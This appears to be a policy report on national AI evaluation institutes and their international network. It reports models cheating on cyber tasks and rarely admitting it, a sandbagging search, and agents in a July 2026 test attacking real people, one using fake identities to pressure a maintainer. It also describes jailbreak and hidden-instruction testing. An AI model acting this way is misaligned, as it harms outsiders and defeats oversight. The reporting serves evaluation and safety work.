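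AISI reported in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, which CAISI also assessed, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI treats this gap as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

### Why a score can be too low or too high

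AISI tests one version of a model, and the developer may keep improving the model afterward. After the April test, AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the first version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10. An institute with a few weeks' access before release can easily miss a change like this.

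Testers may also fail to draw out everything a model can do, a problem known as incomplete elicitation. AISI often cannot retrain a model for a task, though a determined attacker might. Scores also depend on the tools around the model, and two weeks of work on them raised one model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points.

Computing budgets have a similar effect. AISI measures budgets in tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, and allows up to 100 million per attempt on its ranges. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. In July 2026 AISI warned that tests with small budgets could lead policymakers to underestimate models, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Failing a test is therefore only weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

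Tests also become too easy as models improve. AISI estimates a model's "time horizon", the longest task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview then solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, so AISI could no longer measure the model's limit.

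A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Models can do this when told to. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for unprompted sandbagging and found none, although a few models noticed the test and behaved differently. The search relied largely on the models' written reasoning, so it could have missed sandbagging that the reasoning didn't mention. Hiding a test from the model is also difficult. In an AISI experiment in April 2026, an agent inside a sealed test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of a staff member.

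Cheating usually raises a model's score. AISI defines cheating as any action that breaks a task's rules or goes outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI ran each of five models 475 times on cyber tasks, and that cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. A tester who looks only at the final score would credit a cheating model with skills it had not shown, so someone has to read the records of the runs.

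Finally, the ranges are easier than most real targets. AISI acknowledged in April that its networks had no active defenders and that models were not penalized for setting off alarms. It concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. Zero Energy partly addresses this problem, but it also had no active defenders.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI's desire to make its tests realistic contributed to its most serious failure. In late July 2026, it was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. It had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

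In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. The AI Security Institute (AISI) counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in five of Mythos 5's 43 runs included at least one. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no resulting harm in the real world.

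On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI had nothing designed to monitor the tests as they ran.

The agents were trying to complete their task, and AISI had made this kind of behaviour more likely by not telling them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task look impossible to complete legitimately. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed, so bad instructions are only part of the explanation.

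It is also unclear whether the agents understood that their targets were real. The AI Security Institute described its evidence on this as mixed when it disclosed the incident. The question matters because an agent that knew would have disregarded the people it might harm, rather than mistaken a real situation for an exercise.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work. AISI had tightened control of internet access, introduced monitoring during tests, and changed how it designs tests and their environments. The pause overlapped with the weeks in September when AISI had no early access to new American models.

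The incident also led to new testing and guidance. AISI reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In October the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents, including notifying the government.

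### Do the results change anything?

Test results do lead developers to fix problems. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI describes two vulnerabilities that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take control of the agent's session, with about a 50% chance of success. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a larger change, in which the company restructured part of its safeguards after the testers found a universal jailbreak. Both companies have an interest in publicizing such fixes, but their accounts are specific enough to take seriously.

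No developer is publicly known to have delayed or cancelled a release because of an institute's finding. The closest case is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic limited to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. AISI's results supported that caution, but Anthropic made the decision on its own assessment. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts sceptics' point that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more widely, performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. If models with similar scores can be released so differently, the scores probably don't determine release decisions. A developer might have quietly delayed a launch for a few days to fix a fault, but outsiders would have no way of knowing.

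Publication could put more pressure on developers, but the two countries' approaches to it have diverged. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). There is a reasonable case for withholding some details, since a precise account of what a model can attack would also interest attackers. But a general ban would deprive customers and researchers of an independent check on companies' claims.

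CAISI went on to publish assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 assessment, a preliminary one done with AISI, found that the model trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. CAISI's other publications that autumn, under the name CAISSI, included the incident practices and the draft guidance on measuring uplift. These publications are consistent with an instruction aimed mainly at reports on American models. AISI has continued to publish results for named American models, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

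## Institutes in other countries and the international network

At least seven other countries and the European Union have set up bodies comparable to AISI and CAISI. Most study AI risks, write guidance and test models that are already available. There is no public record of any of them testing a frontier model before its release.

| Body | Host | Legal basis | Known funding | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
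| Japan (February 2024) | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | Government decision | ¥8.8 billion in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget | Joint exercises |
| Singapore (May 2024) | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | S$50 million for the whole centre, from 2022 | Led two joint exercises |
| EU AI Office (May 2024) | European Commission | AI Act | Commission budget | Hacking tests in a joint exercise |
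| Korea (November 2024) | ETRI, a state research institute | AI Basic Act, since January 2026 | US$7.2 million over four years for work on synthetic content | Joint exercises, with its own variations |
| Canada (November 2024) | Federal innovation department | Government programme | C$50 million over five years | Joint exercises |
| France, INESIA (early 2025) | Existing state agencies and laboratories | Government decision, no new legal entity | Mainly its members' own budgets | Joint exercises, including its own hacking benchmark |
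| India (January 2025) | Universities and partners under the IndiaAI Mission | Government programme | About ₹205 million for the mission's safety work | Mainly funds research on testing tools |
| Australia (November 2025) | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government decision | A$29.9 million | Joint exercises, at first through the science agency CSIRO |

The sums cover different periods and kinds of work, but the national budgets are all far smaller than the £100 million Britain started with.

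### Japan tries to catch up

The Japanese government has been unusually frank about its institute's weaknesses. In a draft plan of April 2026, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), Cabinet Office officials wrote that the institute lacked the staff and money to build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself, and relied on others instead. The National Institute of Informatics made datasets for checking Japanese-language answers, and NEC was contracted to build an automated testing tool, which the institute published under its own name. Nobody at the institute was looking for backdoors in models. The officials concluded that the institute had only been producing guides for companies.

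At that point Japan's institute had 31 staff, some of them shared with other organisations. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had called for 200, to match Britain. The April plan aims lower, for 60 in the first year and 100 within three years. Funding has grown faster than staff, from ¥380 million in one supplementary budget to ¥8.8 billion in the next. The institute is supposed to build a testing environment first, then evaluate new models from companies that have signed agreements with it, including whether the models could help with chemical and biological weapons.

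Anthropic signed an agreement with Japan's AI safety institute in October 2025. The Cabinet Office's summary covers sharing information, developing tools and benchmarks, and exchanging views on the technology's direction. It does not mention access to unreleased models. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent offered Japan's finance minister access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to The Nation's *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic*. The aim was to help Japan prepare for cyberattacks, not to have the institute test the model.

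Coordination may be as hard as hiring for the Japan AI Safety Institute, which lists 12 ministries and agencies and five research organisations as participants (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). In April, the institute reported that a task force including NTT, NEC and Fujitsu also advises it on improving its testing environment. The national strategy leans towards adoption. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) repeats the goal of becoming "the most AI-friendly country in the world", although it also warns of AI agents that find and exploit software flaws on their own.

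### Smaller institutes and their partners

Japanese officials group the other institutes by strategy into those that build testing capacity inside government (Britain and the United States), those that work through rules (the EU and France), and those that rely on open-source tools and outside researchers (Singapore, Canada and Korea). The grouping is useful but fits France poorly. France's institute, INESIA, coordinates existing bodies, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the national metrology laboratory LNE, and is not a regulator.

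Singapore has probably done the most with this approach. Its institute works alongside the AI Verify Foundation, which the government set up to promote AI testing. The institute ran much of the joint testing on Moonshot, the foundation's open-source toolkit. Canada's institute spends much of its money on outside research and helped AISI launch the Alignment Project.

In July 2026 the Singaporean, Canadian and French bodies each published advice for other evaluators, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. Singapore's advice covered testing whole AI products instead of models alone, and Canada's covered how much evaluators should disclose. France's INESIA advised evaluators short of money or access, as most institutes are, to start with light tests and go deeper only if the results could change a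 decision.

Australia took part in joint testing before it had an institute, using researchers from CSIRO's Data61, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). India set up its institute as a hub with many research partners and has stayed outside the international network. The IndiaAI Mission assigned only about 0.2% of its budget to safety, so the institute would struggle to test frontier models even if developers offered it access.

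### The EU can demand access

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, and the EU's AI Act gives the Commission powers over developers that AISI and CAISI lack. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026.

The heaviest duties fall on models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission, working through the AI Office, can then do the following:

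- It can demand documents and information from the developer.
- If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access to the model for this purpose, including its source code.
- It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access.

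This is still not licensing, because a developer does not need the Commission's approval before release. But a very large company that refuses to give the AI Office access could be fined billions of euros.

Good testing requires skilled staff as well as legal power, and the AI Office has some skilled staff. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that the Office was one of three members to run hacking tests on AI agents that year. By December 2026 the Office had held its enforcement powers for only four months, and it can request information without announcing the request, so it is too early for outsiders to judge how it will use these powers.

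### Korea's AI Basic Act

Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It authorises the science minister to run an AI safety institute, lists the institute's tasks and allows the government to fund it. The tasks include analysing risks, developing evaluation methods and cooperating with other countries. The act gives the institute a basis in law. Two American bills would have given US AISI a similar basis, but they failed to pass in 2024.

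The Act also requires developers to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the ministry if the model's training passes a threshold, which the government set at 10²⁶ operations. The institute supports this work but has no right of its own to demand a model for testing. The ministry can investigate suspected violations and order a company to correct them. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine that small would matter little to a frontier developer, so the Act does more to keep the institute in existence than to get it access to models.

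### China's counterpart

China has no single government institute like AISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its members presented in Paris in February 2025, is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Foreign researchers and officials can use it as a point of contact. Its members keep their own staff and research programmes.

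The Chinese state checks many AI services before release. A company generally has to register a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China and pass a security assessment before offering it to the public. These checks focus heavily on political content, and the regulator is responsible for them, not CnAISDA. China's system is therefore closer to licensing than those of Britain and the United States, but CnAISDA, its counterpart to the institutes, has less of an official testing role than they do.

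CnAISDA is outside the International Network. In July 2025 China proposed its own forum, a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai, as Japan's Cabinet Office notes.

### The International Network

Ten governments and the EU agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The network that followed held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, and the United States was the first chair.

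The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four aims in its mission statement: research, common testing practices, shared approaches to interpreting test results, and helping more countries take part. Members would share results from their own tests "as appropriate", but the statement created no binding duties.

The launch came with more than $11 million in pledges, all for research on synthetic content such as faked images rather than testing frontier models. The total appears to count only one year of Korea's four-year commitment. It includes $4.25 million from foundations and a fund backed partly by AI developers, and $3.8 million from USAID, the American aid agency that the Trump administration dismantled the following year.

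In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network's members dropped "safety" from its name, but the membership did not change. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

In February 2026 the network published eight areas of agreement, including that evaluators should decide in advance what they are testing for, report their uncertainty, and check performance in different languages. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists questions members had not settled, such as how much detail to publish when a method could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

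Members met in Seoul in July and completed their first guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). Its most useful advice is about comparing models fairly. Evaluators should always score different models' answers in the same way, but they may need to prompt each model differently to find the best it can do, because a prompt that suits one model can understate another's ability.

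However, the guide covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out tests of AI agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of uplift, and tests of how a model tends to behave. These are the methods that matter most for dangerous frontier models. The guide also doesn't cover how to interpret results, although a shared approach to this was one of the network's founding aims.

### Three joint exercises

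The first exercise was mainly a trial of the testing process. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They used a set of school maths problems and a reading test, which included questions the text did not answer to check whether the model would make something up. They knew these tests were probably too easy for leading models.

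Even so, Singapore scored 89.9% on the maths problems, while Britain scored 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams compared code and records and traced the gap to how much text they let the model write and how their software extracted its answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

The reading test scores were harder to reconcile because no institute had made a mistake. Britain got 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the United States 82.7. The US team had asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the others kept theirs basic. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* concludes that such choices can significantly change a result. The US institute also tested the model in 14 languages and found it did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

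In its next exercise, which it first reported in February 2025, the network tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. According to *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), members translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Human reviewers rated 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's as acceptable.

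Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. But on privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

Members also used a third model as a judge and compared its ratings with those of human reviewers. The judge and the reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. In these cases, the model under test had often given a warning and then helped anyway. When asked whether someone could run a DNA test on a named person's hair, one model gave practical tips and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it.

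Differences in national law also complicated the reviews. Canadian reviewers had to assess a prompt about violating the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had already expired in Canada. The same answer could therefore be harmful in one country but not in another.

A smaller part of the exercise covered hacking. Britain ran Mistral Large on two benchmarks, one of them French, and Japan and Korea translated tasks. Because the members had agreed on prompts beforehand, they needed much less checking than in 2024, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

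The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on its two strands. In the first, Singapore led tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with 156 tasks per language. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless but involved a file or web page with a hidden instruction to steal data or money. Two unnamed models passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average.

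These rates look alarming partly because they measure competence as well as safety. An agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it, or in some cases because it could not use its tools. Low competence can also make a model look safer. Both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at carrying out Farsi instructions. The Canadian reviewers expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

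Automated judging was also less reliable for agents. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient. They sometimes passed an agent that had started on a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question.

For the hacking strand, Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on 119 tasks and varied the settings. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million barely improved the models' results, but stronger models such as Mythos Preview kept improving with far larger budgets.

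The test environment was a bigger problem. A search for signs of technical faults, such as missing files, flagged 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, 4 of 10 attempts failed because the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py". The report also contains an error, since its detailed results show Model E performing worse as its output became more random, while its summary attributes this to Model F.

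### Is the network worth having?

The exercises are decent evidence that shared methods are useful. Singapore might not have found the fault in its maths test without British and American scores for comparison, and few institutes could have found reviewers for Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili on their own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the multilingual findings in its guidance on jailbreaks.

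The argument that the network reduces duplicated testing is weaker so far. Members have often repeated the same tests on purpose to compare methods. The network would reduce duplication more if AISI or CAISI tested a new model and shared the results with the other members, but their agreements with developers keep much of that information confidential, and members have promised to share only what they consider appropriate.

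The network has not evened out its members' access or capacity. The models the network named in its first two exercises were all open-weight. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks and reviewed answers in Kiswahili, but the Japan AI Safety Institute lists it only as a participant, without an institute of its own. Membership did not prevent Britain, the network's coordinator, from losing access in September 2026.

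American aims have changed too. The United States led the first exercise and contributed to the second, but Seah and colleagues do not list it among the participants in the third. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (February 2026) said that CAISI took part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also promised to keep advocating for US interests in the network. Other members may reasonably wonder whether an American proposal is meant to improve a test or to help American companies.

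The network's technical work has held up better than this language might suggest. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and the 2026 guide builds on NIST's draft guidance. Questions such as how to extract an answer or set a token limit are also not very political. Members are more likely to disagree seriously about which dangers to test for and who may see the results, and the network has mostly left both decisions to them. Its next guidance is due to focus on AI agents, which would bring it closer to the tests that AISI and CAISI run on frontier models.
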